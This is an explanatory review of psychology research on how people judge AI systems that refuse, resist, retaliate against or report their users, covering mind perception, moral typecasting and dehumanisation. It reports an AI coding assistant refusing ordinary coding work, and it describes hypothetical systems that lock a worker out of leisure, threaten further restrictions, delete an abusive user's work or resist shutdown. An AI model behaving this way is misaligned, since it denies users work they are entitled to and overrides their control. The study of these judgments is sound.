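# How people morally judge AI systems that resist, refuse or retaliate against users

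## The behaviours being judged and how moral judgment is measured

AI systems do not always do what their users want. A chatbot may decline a request, an assistant may hold to a decision while its user objects, and a company that monitors conversations may pass a user's messages to the police. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study whether people find such conduct acceptable, whom they blame for it, and whether they would judge a human differently for the same thing. The answers matter to developers, who decide how far a product may go against the person using it. Most of the concepts in this research come from older work on how people judge one another, and they need some care when applied to machines.

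### Four behaviours

Refusal means declining to do what a user asks, without doing anything further to the user. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* (2025) describes a mild case, in which a programmer lost some time and some code. The programmer was building a racing game with Cursor, an AI coding assistant. After 750 to 800 lines, Cursor stopped, said that writing more code would amount to completing the user's work, and recommended that the programmer develop the logic without it.

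An AI system resists when it holds to a refusal, a judgment or an ongoing activity while a user pressures it or tries to stop it. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) used such a scenario in interviews with 28 members of the public. A worker asks an AI system for some leisure, but the system blocks everything except work for 48 hours so that the worker will meet a deadline. The system does not give in when the worker protests and claims a right to rest.

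Retaliation means penalising a person for what they did. The same scenario comes close to this when it ends with a threat of further restrictions if the worker attempts an override, but the threat is never carried out. Banks designed the story as an example of oppression, so it is not a neutral example. In some experiments, people watch film of a robot that does fight back.

Third-party defence means acting against one person, possibly the user, to protect someone else. A South Korean news report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI detected and reviewed the messages, then reported him to the FBI. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, including two years with an electronic monitor.

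These examples are ordered only roughly by the harm done, from a few missing lines of code to a criminal record. A user in distress can lose much more from a refusal than the answer itself. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes people who had come to treat a chatbot as a kind of therapist and then met a scripted line such as "I can't continue this conversation." It argues that such an abrupt ending can leave a person isolated at the worst moment.

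People, rather than the AI, sometimes decide whether to report a user. In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI described how an automated system flagged the account of the person responsible for the Tumbler Ridge attack, after which human reviewers considered whether to tell the police. They closed the account in June 2025 but made no referral, because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Anthropic seems to have used a similar process in a Florida case. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that the company alerted police to a chat with its Claude model in which a woman allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) reports that, according to the arrest report, safety systems flagged the chat and a human review followed, though Anthropic had not confirmed the case. OpenAI reported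 more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Someone who approves or disapproves of "the AI that called the police" is therefore judging a company and its staff as well as a model.

Findings about one of these behaviours do not easily apply to another, partly because people judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful actions. *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* found this in every domain where it tested the effect, from injury and theft to littering. A chatbot that declines a request is omitting something, while a robot that strikes a person or a company that phones the police is acting. The research concerned human wrongdoers, but if the pattern holds for machines, people should judge a refusal more leniently than either of those actions, other things being equal.

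The reasons for acting also differ, and they can change how people judge an act. Malle (2021) points out in *Moral Judgments* that injuring someone is morally wrong, but not if it is genuine self-defence. A robot's hitting back can be justified only by what someone did to it, and people will accept that as self-defence only if they think the robot has a self that someone could hurt. A report to the police, however, can be justified by the danger to another person. An experiment on the robot is therefore weak evidence of how people would judge the police report, and even weaker evidence of how they would judge a chatbot that refuses to answer a question.

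### Mind perception

Whether people think so is a question about mind perception, the judgment that something has a mind. The standard starting point is a one-page paper by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that people rank things on a single scale from less mind to more. Gray and colleagues ran an online survey about 13 characters, including a baby, a five-year-old girl, adult men and women, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and marked which character in each pair had more of it. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

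The researchers then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. The first, which they named experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, which they named agency, included self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 percent of the variation in the ratings and agency for only a further 8 percent, but agency mattered a great deal for blame.

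Kismet was rated as having some agency and hardly any experience. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) places its agency between the levels of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old, and its experience at about the level of the dead woman.

Other respondents compared the same characters on moral questions. When asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, they tended to choose the one with more agency, the perceived ability to plan and control itself. These judgments had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience, the perceived ability to feel. When asked which character it would be more painful to harm, they tended to choose the one with more experience, with correlations of 0.85 for experience and 0.26 for agency.

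Those correlations rest on 13 data points, only one of which is a machine. Every rating was also relative, so the survey shows how Kismet compared with a frog or a baby, not how much mind respondents thought it had. Kismet also bears little resemblance to a current chatbot. Gray and colleagues described it to respondents as a "sociable" machine that communicated by gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles," whereas a language model has no face and communicates in full paragraphs. The two dimensions have held up well enough for later work on robots to use them, but Kismet's position on them in 2007 can't be assumed to hold for current chatbots.

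Agency and experience correspond to an old distinction in philosophy between moral agents and moral patients. A moral agent is someone or something that people see as able to do right or wrong, and so as open to blame or praise, while a moral patient is one they see as able to be wronged or helped. Gray and Wegner (2009), in *Moral Typecasting*, illustrate the pair with theft, which needs both a thief and a victim, since a missing object is merely lost if no one is responsible. Most adults are both agents and patients, and both qualities come in degrees. The paper's hypothesis, moral typecasting, is that seeing someone in one role makes it harder to see them in the other.

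Perceiving a mind and assigning it a moral role are separate steps, and researchers measure them separately. Ladak and colleagues measured agency by asking to what extent an entity can make plans and exercise self-control. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. People might rate a chess program highly on planning without thinking it can do wrong.

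### What researchers ask

Studies in this field report that people found a machine's conduct "acceptable", "wrong", "blameworthy" or "satisfying", but these terms are not interchangeable. Malle separates four classes of moral judgment. An evaluation is a quick sense that something is good or bad. A norm judgment concerns what an agent may or should do, and includes judgments of acceptability and permissibility. A wrongness judgment marks an intentional act as a violation of a moral norm. Blame is the most demanding because it applies to the agent as well as the act, and people who assign it consider whether the agent caused the outcome, whether it meant to, what its reasons were and whether it could have prevented the harm.

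People's judgments of the same act can differ depending on which of these questions they are asked. In one experiment that Malle reviews, participants considered a runaway train that will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Asked beforehand whether diverting the train was permissible, 65 percent said it was. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35 percent of those who learned that the person had diverted it should have called that wrong, but 49 percent did. Other studies found almost no difference between the wordings. Malle suspects this is because they asked every question after the act and on a rating scale, which may have led people to treat the questions as the same. His explanation is plausible, but no one had tested it properly when he wrote.

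In studies of humans and artificial agents facing the same moral dilemma, blame varied with the justifications people were willing to grant each kind of agent, but judgments of what the agent should do did not. An experimenter who asks only what the agent should have done could therefore conclude that people hold humans and machines to the same standard, and miss the difference in blame.

Satisfaction is an even less direct measure of moral judgment. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States make requests to a chatbot, with a motive supplied by the researchers. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales, including how satisfied they were and how appropriate the reply was "from an ethical standpoint". When the chatbot complied in full, satisfaction averaged 5.52 and appropriateness 5.96. When it refused and explained why, satisfaction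 fell by 2.68 points, to about 2.8, and appropriateness by only 1.45, to about 4.5. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people were dissatisfied with the refusal but still thought it slightly more appropriate than not.

Approval did not extend to a bare refusal with no reason, which scored about 3.6 on appropriateness, below the midpoint. The wording of the ethical question may also have narrowed the gap, because participants had to consider how well the reply balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, so a reply could lose marks for ethics by being unhelpful.

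In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 599 participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones but were more satisfied with the false answers than with a refusal. The refusals were for lack of knowledge rather than on moral grounds, but the result is a reason to be cautious about satisfaction scores in general. This matters because developers use human preference ratings to evaluate and tune their models.

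Trust, the willingness to rely on a system, need not follow satisfaction either. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would take a system's refusals as a sign of caution and so believe it more when it did answer. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that never did.

### Who is judging

Moral judgments of the same act also vary with the judge's relation to it. In the Florida case that 박 reports, the man whose messages went to the FBI, the woman he had threatened, and the people who read about it afterwards would probably judge the act differently.

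*It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites earlier evidence that people blame AI more readily when doing so serves their own interest, and a user whom a system has refused or reported has an interest in finding it at fault. Onlookers lack that motive, but Banks, drawing on research about psychological distance, notes that people judge remote violations more by principle and less by circumstance, and tend to judge them more severely. An onlooker may therefore be harsher than the user on a machine that breaks a rule, and perhaps more forgiving of one that keeps it.

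The person protected is closest to the harm, which could affect their verdict. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, participants told to share the pain of someone hurt by accident assigned more punishment to the person who caused the injury, but did not rate the act as more wrong. Similarly, a woman whose former partner has threatened her might well want a severe response to him without holding any special view about whether chatbots should report their users.

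Most of the evidence comes from people in only two of these positions. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues put their participants in the user's position, although Zheng's participants acted out a motive someone else had written. Banks made interviewees onlookers by showing them screenshots of other people's conversations. None of these researchers questioned anyone whom a machine had protected.

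### Asymmetric judgment

A moral judgment is asymmetric when people judge the same act differently depending on whether a human or a machine did it. To detect this, researchers have to keep the act the same and change only the actor. They usually run a vignette experiment, in which each participant judges a randomly assigned version of a short written or filmed scenario. For example, half the participants might read that a human adviser declined a request, while the other half read that a chatbot declined it in the same words.

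Many striking results do not meet this condition. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants gave the system an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45. These ratings concern different conduct, because the user made an innocuous request and the system chose the crime, so they don't show that people blame machines more than humans. A human assistant who hacked the accounts on the same instruction might have been blamed just as much.

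Ladak and colleagues cite a study in which Stuart and Kneer described a decision to use a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater, and varied whether the decision-maker was a human, a corporation or a robot. Participants blamed the robot to some degree, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation.

That result does not settle whether people generally blame AI more or less than humans. Banks reads the literature as showing that people usually blame AI more for similar behaviour, while *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites research in which people judged the human more harshly for the same harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) suggests that the findings disagree because the answer depends on the comparison. In one study, where a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made errors, people blamed the automated driver less. In another, people blamed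 automated drivers more in every situation tested.

Protective behaviour makes the comparison even harder, because changing the actor may change what people think the act was. A person who strikes back at an attacker is protecting a body that feels pain. Participants who believe that a robot feels nothing won't see the same movements by a robot as defence against pain. If they judge the robot more harshly, they may be applying a double standard, or they may be applying a single standard to what they take to be two different situations. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they also measure how much experience people attribute to the robot and what reasons for acting they are prepared to grant it.

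## What moral typecasting and rival theories predict

A robot that hits back at an attacker can look like a wrongdoer or like a victim defending itself. Moral typecasting predicts that people will struggle to see it as both, and that the role they give it first will affect how they judge its later actions. The hypothesis comes from research on humans, where the evidence is mixed. Several rival theories predict different reactions to the same behaviour.

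### The moral dyad

Gray and Wegner begin by distinguishing relationships that run both ways from those that run one way. If Anna belongs with Ben, then Ben belongs with Anna, but if Anna dominates Ben, Ben does not dominate Anna. Stealing, hurting and rescuing run one way, because one party acts and the other is acted on. Gray and Wegner call this pair the moral dyad and propose that people use it as a template for moral events in general.

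People who apply the template and already know whether someone is an agent or a patient should infer that the person is not the other. They should therefore think that heroes and villains feel less pain and pleasure than other people, and that victims deserve less blame when they do wrong. Because an agent needs someone to act on, a person standing next to an agent should also start to look like a patient, and a person standing next to a patient should look more like an agent. These roles should outlast the event that created them and carry over into unrelated situations.

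Gray and Wegner argue that moral typecasting is compatible with the 2007 mind survey, even though agency and experience emerged from the survey as separate dimensions rather than as opposites. If each character is a point on a graph of agency against experience, turning the graph's axes by 45 degrees gives two new axes. The first, agency plus experience, is how much mind a character has overall. The second, agency minus experience, is whether that mind leans toward agency or experience, and typecasting is a claim about this second axis.

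However, *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) cites a reanalysis in which the survey's raw agency and experience scores had a correlation of 0.90. With both scores on a common scale, the overall amount of mind accounts for 95 percent of the variation, and the difference between agency and experience accounts for only 5 percent. A trade-off could still exist between characters with similar amounts of mind, such as two adults. It is harder to apply to machines, because whatever makes a chatbot seem more of an agent may make it seem to have more mind overall, including more capacity to suffer.

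### The seven studies

In Study 1a, 69 people saw pictures of Sam, who pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and Roger, whose leg is cut by a shard. Each was either 5 or 25 years old. On seven-point scales, participants rated Sam's responsibility at 5.29 when he was an adult and 3.86 when he was a child, but they rated Roger's pain at 4.63 when he was an adult and 5.76 when he was a child. In Study 1b, participants held a man with a severe intellectual disability less responsible for both crimes and rescues than a man with no disability, and thought him more able to feel pain and pleasure.

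Both results fit typecasting, but common sense predicts them too. The result of Study 2 is less obvious. Participants imagined 14 people stepping barefoot on broken glass, including Mother Teresa, Hitler, Britney Spears, an orphan and a network administrator. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants thought the glass would cause them, with a correlation of −0.67. The relationship held whether the researchers left out the villains or the saints.

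Study 3 tested for cause and effect by describing two men, Michael and Jeffrey, who differed in only one respect. In one version, Jeffrey led a walkout against a chief executive who planned to scrap environmental policies, and Michael followed him. Someone later spilled scalding coffee on both. Participants leaned towards saying that Michael felt more pain, averaging 3.16 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant they could not decide. When Jeffrey instead took the lead in introducing polluting policies, they leaned the same way but less strongly, at 3.64. Sensitivity to pain also affected judgments of responsibility. When Jeffrey was described as genetically less sensitive to pain, participants held him slightly more responsible for a car the two men had stolen together.

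Study 4 is the most relevant to machines, because it separated moral agency from agency in general. In its two stories, Jeffrey persuaded Michael either to leave a restaurant without paying or to book particular flights for a business trip. The 103 participants thought Jeffrey had acted more intentionally than Michael in both stories, but they thought he was less sensitive to pain than Michael only in the story where he had done something wrong. In a second experiment, participants thought a determined chief executive was more likely to fall victim to a murderer than a nursing-home worker who was secretly a psychopath. This is weaker evidence, because a psychopath may seem harder to catch off guard.

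Study 5 tested whether roles carry over from one event to another. The 101 participants read that Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk while the two were competing for a promotion, and that Michael lost his job. They then read that each man had short-changed a waitress, and that each had tripped and scraped his hands. Participants thought Michael deserved less blame than Jeffrey for the short-changing and felt more pain from the fall, but both average ratings were only about a quarter of a point from the midpoint of the scale.

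Study 6 tested the inference about bystanders. The 76 participants read about David, a science teacher sharing a train cabin with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or a frightened eleven-year-old on his way to an orphanage. Terrorists board the train and torture the passengers, who later overthrow them. On a four-point scale, participants rated David's responsibility for the revolt at 2.46 when he was with the orphan and 2.07 when he was with the pilot. They rated his sensitivity to pain at 1.54 with the orphan and 2.07 with the pilot. Typecasting predicts this pattern, but ordinary contrast could also explain it, since most people would seem tougher next to a frightened child than next to a decorated pilot.

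In Study 7, participants divided three imaginary pills between the two people in each of 21 pairs. Half the participants divided pills that would cause a few minutes of pain, and the other half divided pills that would cause a few minutes of pleasure. Ted Bundy, a serial killer, received the most pain, followed by the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, then a teacher and a radiology technician, and finally an orphan and a rape victim. The pleasure pills followed the opposite order. Punishment could explain Bundy's share of the pain, but neither reward nor punishment easily explains why the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa received more pain than a technician. One participant reasoned that the Dalai Lama could bear it because he had achieved so much. However, the instructions had reminded participants that some people may be more sensitive than others, which encouraged them to divide the pills on that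 basis.

Gray and Wegner applied the idea to blame in a 2011 paper, *To escape blame, don't be a hero – be a victim*. Typecasting implies that a history of suffering should reduce the blame someone receives for wrongdoing, but a record of good deeds should not, because a hero is still seen as an agent. The paper's findings supported both predictions.

In most of the 2009 studies, participants compared two people directly. Gray and Wegner chose this method because some of the effects had been harder to detect in pretests without it. Experiments on AI often show each participant only one actor, so they could miss a typecasting effect.

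### Replications and criticisms

A public atlas of replications lists only one of Gray and Wegner's work, and it succeeded. In 2018 a multi-laboratory project repeated Study 1a with 8,002 people. Participants rated the adult's responsibility at 5.41 and the child's at 3.77, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.80 in the original. They also thought the child felt more pain. The result is solid, but common sense explains Study 1a better than it explains the other studies, and replicating it does little to show whether people think saints feel less pain.

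In *A Registered Replication Report of Moral Typecasting Effect*, Xiao planned a broader test, partly because earlier studies had small samples, used single questions to measure complex judgments, and offered incomplete evidence that good and bad deeds have the same effect. The project's abstract still had blanks where the results would go.

Arico (2012), in *Breaking Out of Moral Typecasting*, objects to both the theory and the data. He argues that the dyad is too narrow to cover all of morality, and that the results may come from confounding features of the characters. The Red Cross pilot, for example, does good, but he is also an adult with military experience, which might be why people expect him to withstand torture. Michael and Jeffrey are better matched, though a man who leads a walkout may still seem tougher than one who follows. The flight-booking story partly answers this, because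 taking charge there did not make Jeffrey seem less sensitive, but booking a flight takes less nerve than walking out on a bill.

Gray's later work broadens the theory to answer the charge that it is too narrow. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) added dyadic completion, in which people who see suffering look for an agent behind it, and people who see wrongdoing look for a victim. Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, concede that the early claims went beyond the evidence. In their revised version, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how bad it makes them feel, and how much harm they perceive. The agent can be anything that seems to have intentions, including a company or a god, and the patient can be anything that seems vulnerable. This flexibility lets the theory cover machines easily but also makes it harder to refute, since defenders can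 tell a critic who finds no victim that participants perceived one.

A rival account of blame does not rely on typecasting. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) hold that blame requires warrant, meaning that people must be able to back up their blame. One familiar ground for leniency is justification. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of harming someone who was about to harm innocent people. On this view, victims who hit back receive less blame because the attack gave them a reason.

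*The Prototype Model of Blame*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, objects to dividing blame into discrete steps in a fixed order and argues that this account leaves out typecasting and dyadic completion. Study 5 gives the objection some support, because being framed by Jeffrey gave Michael no reason to cheat a waitress, yet participants still blamed him less. But they were comparing the two men, so they may simply have been harsher on Jeffrey, who had already shown himself to be dishonest.

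### Dehumanisation of harmful actors

Research on dehumanisation, the tendency to deny others the traits that make them seem fully human, poses the most direct challenge to moral typecasting. Khamitov and colleagues argue that if typecasting were right, people would see someone who does serious harm as having more agency than someone who does nothing morally significant. In six studies they found the reverse. In the first, 60 American adults read about a man who either mugged people at night, spent his nights providing food and shelter, or worked in retail. Participants rated him on seven agency-related abilities, such as planning. The charitable man averaged 5.95 out of 7, the retail worker 5.06 and the mugger 3.35. Participants also thought the mugger less deserving of protection from harm.

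Dislike does not seem to explain all of this. Participants gave lower agency ratings to a taxi driver who tortured stray animals even after the researchers adjusted for how much participants liked him. In another study, the researchers tried to make a harmful man likeable but had little success, and participants liked him less than a helpful man designed to be unlikeable. The pattern held only partly for a fictional cigarette company. Participants attributed more agency to it when its cigarettes were less harmful than usual, but their ratings did not clearly change when its cigarettes were especially harmful.

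Khamitov and colleagues considered two reasons why people might deny agency to wrongdoers. They might infer from the harm that the person is irrational or lacks self-control, or they might want to make punishment easier to justify. In the last study, participants gave an offender with a more rational motive an average agency rating of 3.79, and one with a less rational motive 3.26. Making participants keener to punish the offender did not change his agency rating, although it made them see him as less human in other respects. The evidence therefore favours the first explanation.

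Some of this disagreement comes from measuring agency differently. Gray and Wegner mostly measured it through blame, praise and intention, while Khamitov and colleagues asked about mental capacities. A mugger can be entirely to blame for a robbery and still seem impulsive and bad at planning. The agency dimension also includes the capacity for morality, on which a mugger would rate low almost by definition. Khamitov and colleagues consider intention too weak a basis for typecasting, since people attribute it to almost anyone who acts. They allow that the theory may hold in a narrower form, perhaps only for people who do good, or only as the claim that harmful people seem less able to suffer. Even then, people might think a cruel person feels less because cruelty suggests callousness, rather than because of typecasting.

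If an AI system harms someone, typecasting predicts that people will attribute more agency to it and less capacity to suffer, whereas dehumanisation predicts that they will attribute less of both. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) supports the dehumanisation account, because participants attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. The implications for blame are less clear. Khamitov and colleagues point out that a lack of self-control can reduce blame, as it does for people with mental impairments, but can also increase it by suggesting that the offender is a continuing danger.

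### Applying typecasting to AI

Suppose a user spends an hour insulting and threatening a chatbot, and the chatbot then deletes some of the user's saved work. Typecasting gives two opposite predictions about how people will judge the deletion.

If people think first about the abuse, and accept that a chatbot can be abused, they will see the chatbot as a patient and therefore as less of an agent. They will see the user as the agent, so they should think that losing the work hurts the user less than it would hurt someone else. Both judgments reduce how much they blame the chatbot for deleting the work.

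But people might first see the chatbot as an agent, for example if it had wrongly rejected the user's insurance claim before the insults began. It should then seem less able to suffer, so the insults count for less. The user, having suffered from the rejection, becomes the patient, and losing the work seems more painful. Both changes increase the chatbot's blame. If researchers learned which role people had given the chatbot only after seeing their verdict, they could make typecasting fit either result.

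Because respondents to the 2007 survey gave the robot more agency than experience, people may by default see machines more readily as agents than as victims. Yet the flight-booking result implies that skill at planning isn't enough for a machine to be cast as an agent, and that people must also think it can do right or wrong. People may also do some of this casting before any particular event. *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm* suggests that gender stereotypes make it easier to see men as perpetrators and women as victims. By analogy, people might be quicker to see a small robot with large eyes as a victim than a system that processes insurance claims, though this is speculative.

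Participants who read a story in which a robot is abused won't necessarily see the robot as a victim. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* treats a robot's moral patient status as part of the observer's mental model, meaning their beliefs about what robots are and how they work. Its author had found that changing a robot's behaviour did not reliably produce particular reactions, because how people perceived the behaviour mattered more than the form it took.

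A better test would give all participants the same facts but randomize whether they learned first about the abuse or the rejected claim. Before learning of the deletion, they would rate how much the chatbot could suffer and how responsible it was for its actions. It would count against typecasting if the two ratings rose together, or if the order changed the ratings but not the blame. A version with a human claims handler would show whether the effect was specific to machines.

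The story could also have the chatbot overcharge a customer who had nothing to do with the abuse. Being abused might justify deleting the abuser's work, but it wouldn't justify cheating a stranger. If people also judged the overcharging more leniently when the chatbot had been abused, typecasting would be a better explanation than justification. None of the seven studies measured how much blame people think victims deserve for turning on the person who hurt them, so the prediction about retaliation is an extrapolation even for humans.

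Refusal is harder to fit into the dyad because it's not always clear who the patient is. If a chatbot declines to help with a school essay, the only possible patient is the student. If it declines to help someone stalk a former partner, the former partner is a potential victim and the user a potential wrongdoer, so the refusal should attract little blame and perhaps some praise. Resistance raises the same question, but the user's pressure might also make the AI system look like a patient.

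Third-party defence involves three parties, but the dyad has only two roles. Suppose an AI system reports a user who has threatened someone. People who focus on the threat will see the user as the agent and the threatened person as the patient. People who focus on the report may see the system as the agent and the user as the patient, especially if the user loses a job over it. Typecasting does not predict which pair people will notice. If they admire the system as a rescuer, Study 7 implies that they will be less concerned about any harm it suffers.

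### Fear, emotion and service

Under each of three other explanations, people have a reason to object to a machine's behaviour that wouldn't apply to a human. These explanations are less precise than typecasting, so their predictions have to be inferred.

One rival explanation is fear of machine rebellion. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. People who have this fear may treat a single act of defiance as a warning about what machines could do later. In Schein and Gray's terms, they perceive harm to people in general, even if the user loses very little. They should object most to behaviour that escapes human control, such as resisting shutdown, however badly the user has behaved. They should also become more suspicious of other AI systems, a form of moral spillover. If they disapproved only of the system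 that misbehaved, fear of rebellion would be a poor explanation.

People may also expect machines to be unemotional, because they believe machines have little experience. Anger from a chatbot would then seem out of place. If so, people should accept a calm refusal more readily than an angry one, even if both deny the user the same thing. They should accept retaliation least, because it looks like anger even when the machine says nothing. However, people can be surprised by behavior without morally condemning it. Schein and Gray give the example of an adult who spits in their own soup before eating it, which is disgusting and breaks a norm but lacks the force of a moral wrong. An angry machine that harms nobody might likewise seem faulty or unsettling rather than immoral.

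The remaining idea is that a machine's role is to serve, so people judge it by whether it keeps to that role, regardless of whether it can suffer. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are a well-known version. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey humans unless doing so would break that first rule, and it may protect itself only when this conflicts with neither duty. Someone who thinks this way could accept a refusal to help with a crime but not a refusal to write an essay, and would never accept retaliation on the machine's own behalf. Defending someone else is harder to judge, because the duty to prevent harm can conflict with the ban on injuring the attacker.

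These explanations can be hard to tell apart, since all three predict that people will dislike an angry robot that hits its owner. Their predictions differ more for a calm machine that refuses to be switched off. If people fear rebellion, they should disapprove strongly, whereas if they mainly expect machines to be calm, they should disapprove little. On the service view, their disapproval should depend on whether the person switching the machine off has the authority to do so. The table shows what each theory implies for the four behaviours. Most entries are inferences from the theories rather than published predictions.

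| Theory | Refusal | Resistance | Retaliation | Third-party defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting, with the AI first seen as a victim | Less blame | Less blame | Less blame, and less concern for the user | Less blame, but also less credit |
| Typecasting, with the AI first seen as an agent | More blame if the user seems to be the one harmed | More blame, and the user's pressure counts for little | More blame, and earlier abuse counts for little | Praise if people focus on the person protected, blame if they focus on the user |
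| Dehumanisation | Little effect unless the refusal seems harmful | Little effect unless the resistance seems harmful | The AI seems to have less mind and moral standing; blame could rise or fall | Less mind if the act seems harmful, more if it seems benevolent |
| Blame based on reasons | Depends on the reason for refusing | Depends on the reason for holding out | Less blame only if people accept the provocation as a justification | Little blame if the danger was real |
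| Fear of machine rebellion | Mild unease | Strong disapproval, especially of resisting shutdown | Strong disapproval, whatever the provocation | Some unease, even when the outcome is good |
| Machines should be unemotional | Acceptable if calm | Acceptable if calm | Disapproval, because it looks like anger | Acceptable if calm |
| Machines should serve | Wrong unless the request is harmful | Wrong if the user has legitimate authority | Always wrong | Acceptable if it prevents harm without injuring anyone |

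## Experiments on the mind and blame people assign to machines

Researchers have measured how much mind and moral standing people attribute to machines, and tested how these impressions change when a machine harms someone or gets hurt. Most of these experiments involve accidents, assaults or sabotage, so they offer only indirect evidence about how people judge protective behaviour by machines.

### Ratings of current systems

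Ladak and colleagues ran the broadest survey, recruiting 975 people in the United States, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AI systems and 12 other things, and rated them from 0 to 100. The ratings of moral patiency measured how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

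| Rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, a robot puppy: 21.9 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy: 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner: 4.9 | Jennie: 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Roomba: 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car: 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba: 18.4 | Jennie: 35.9 | 95.4 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and they rated every AI below an ant on moral patiency. They were more willing to hold machines responsible, rating ChatGPT's moral agency close to a cat's and the Tesla's close to a chimpanzee's, though they rated every AI well below a corporation. A chatbot that retaliates against abuse is therefore at a disadvantage, because most people think that abuse can barely hurt it but that it can do some wrong.

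Entities rated as better planners weren't always rated higher on moral agency. Cicero, a board-game program, scored highest on agency but fairly low on moral agency, perhaps because, unlike a car, it can't kill anyone. One of the two moral agency questions was how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, so the scores may partly reflect how much harm participants could imagine it doing.

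The survey offers little support for a trade-off between being seen as a moral agent and being seen as a moral patient. AIs that seemed more able to feel also received higher moral agency ratings, and perceived experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as perceived agency did. However, the survey measured general impressions, while typecasting mainly concerns how people see an entity once it has taken on a role in a particular event.

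### Autonomy and sentience

The way an AI is described can change these impressions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans, who read about a fictional "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. In the autonomous description, Corion could turn itself on, and it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat because it wanted to. In the sentient description, it felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came into the room. Other participants read that Corion could do neither. The last two experiments used all four combinations of autonomous or not and sentient or not.

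Autonomy made AI seem more threatening. In the first experiment, participants who read about an autonomous Corion agreed more strongly that AIs may harm people, by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect appeared again in both experiments that tested autonomy and sentience together, but it was small, accounting for about 0.3 percent of the variation in perceived threat in the largest experiment. Sentience raised perceived threat when it was tested alone, but not in either combined experiment. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that an AI is sentient may assume it is also autonomous.

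Both descriptions increased moral concern for AIs, measured by how strongly people agreed, for example, that AIs deserve respectful treatment. The description of sentience had the larger effect in the combined experiments, though the difference was small in the last one. Neither description reliably changed support for banning advanced AI.

The experiments suggest that an assistant that appears to decide for itself when to refuse might seem both slightly more threatening and slightly more deserving of concern. In the story, Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime, but the reported results don't include how much participants themselves blamed Corion, so the experiments don't show which description raises blame.

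### Harmful robots and harmed robots

*Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* describes three experiments on whether people attribute more agency to a robot that harms someone, as typecasting predicts, or less, as dehumanisation predicts. All three involve an elderly man who falls or is about to fall.

In one experiment, 125 people read about a care robot that either attacked a man as he tripped or failed to support him. They attributed less agency and consciousness to the robot that attacked, as dehumanisation predicts, but about the same capacity for experience. However, they rated even the attack as closer to accidental than intentional, with an average of 2.86 on a scale from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional). If many of them thought the robot had malfunctioned, its low agency score is weak evidence of how people see a robot that means to do harm.

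Another 112 people saw an image of a robot attacking the man with a club, reaching out to him or showing no intention at all. The attack did seem intentional to them, but agency ratings did not differ reliably between the three robots. The helpful robot scored 3.39 out of 7 on experience, compared with 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the unresponsive one. The difference therefore came from a higher rating for the helpful robot, as the attacker scored no lower than the robot that did nothing. The helpful robot's facial expression may have raised its score by looking like fear for the man.

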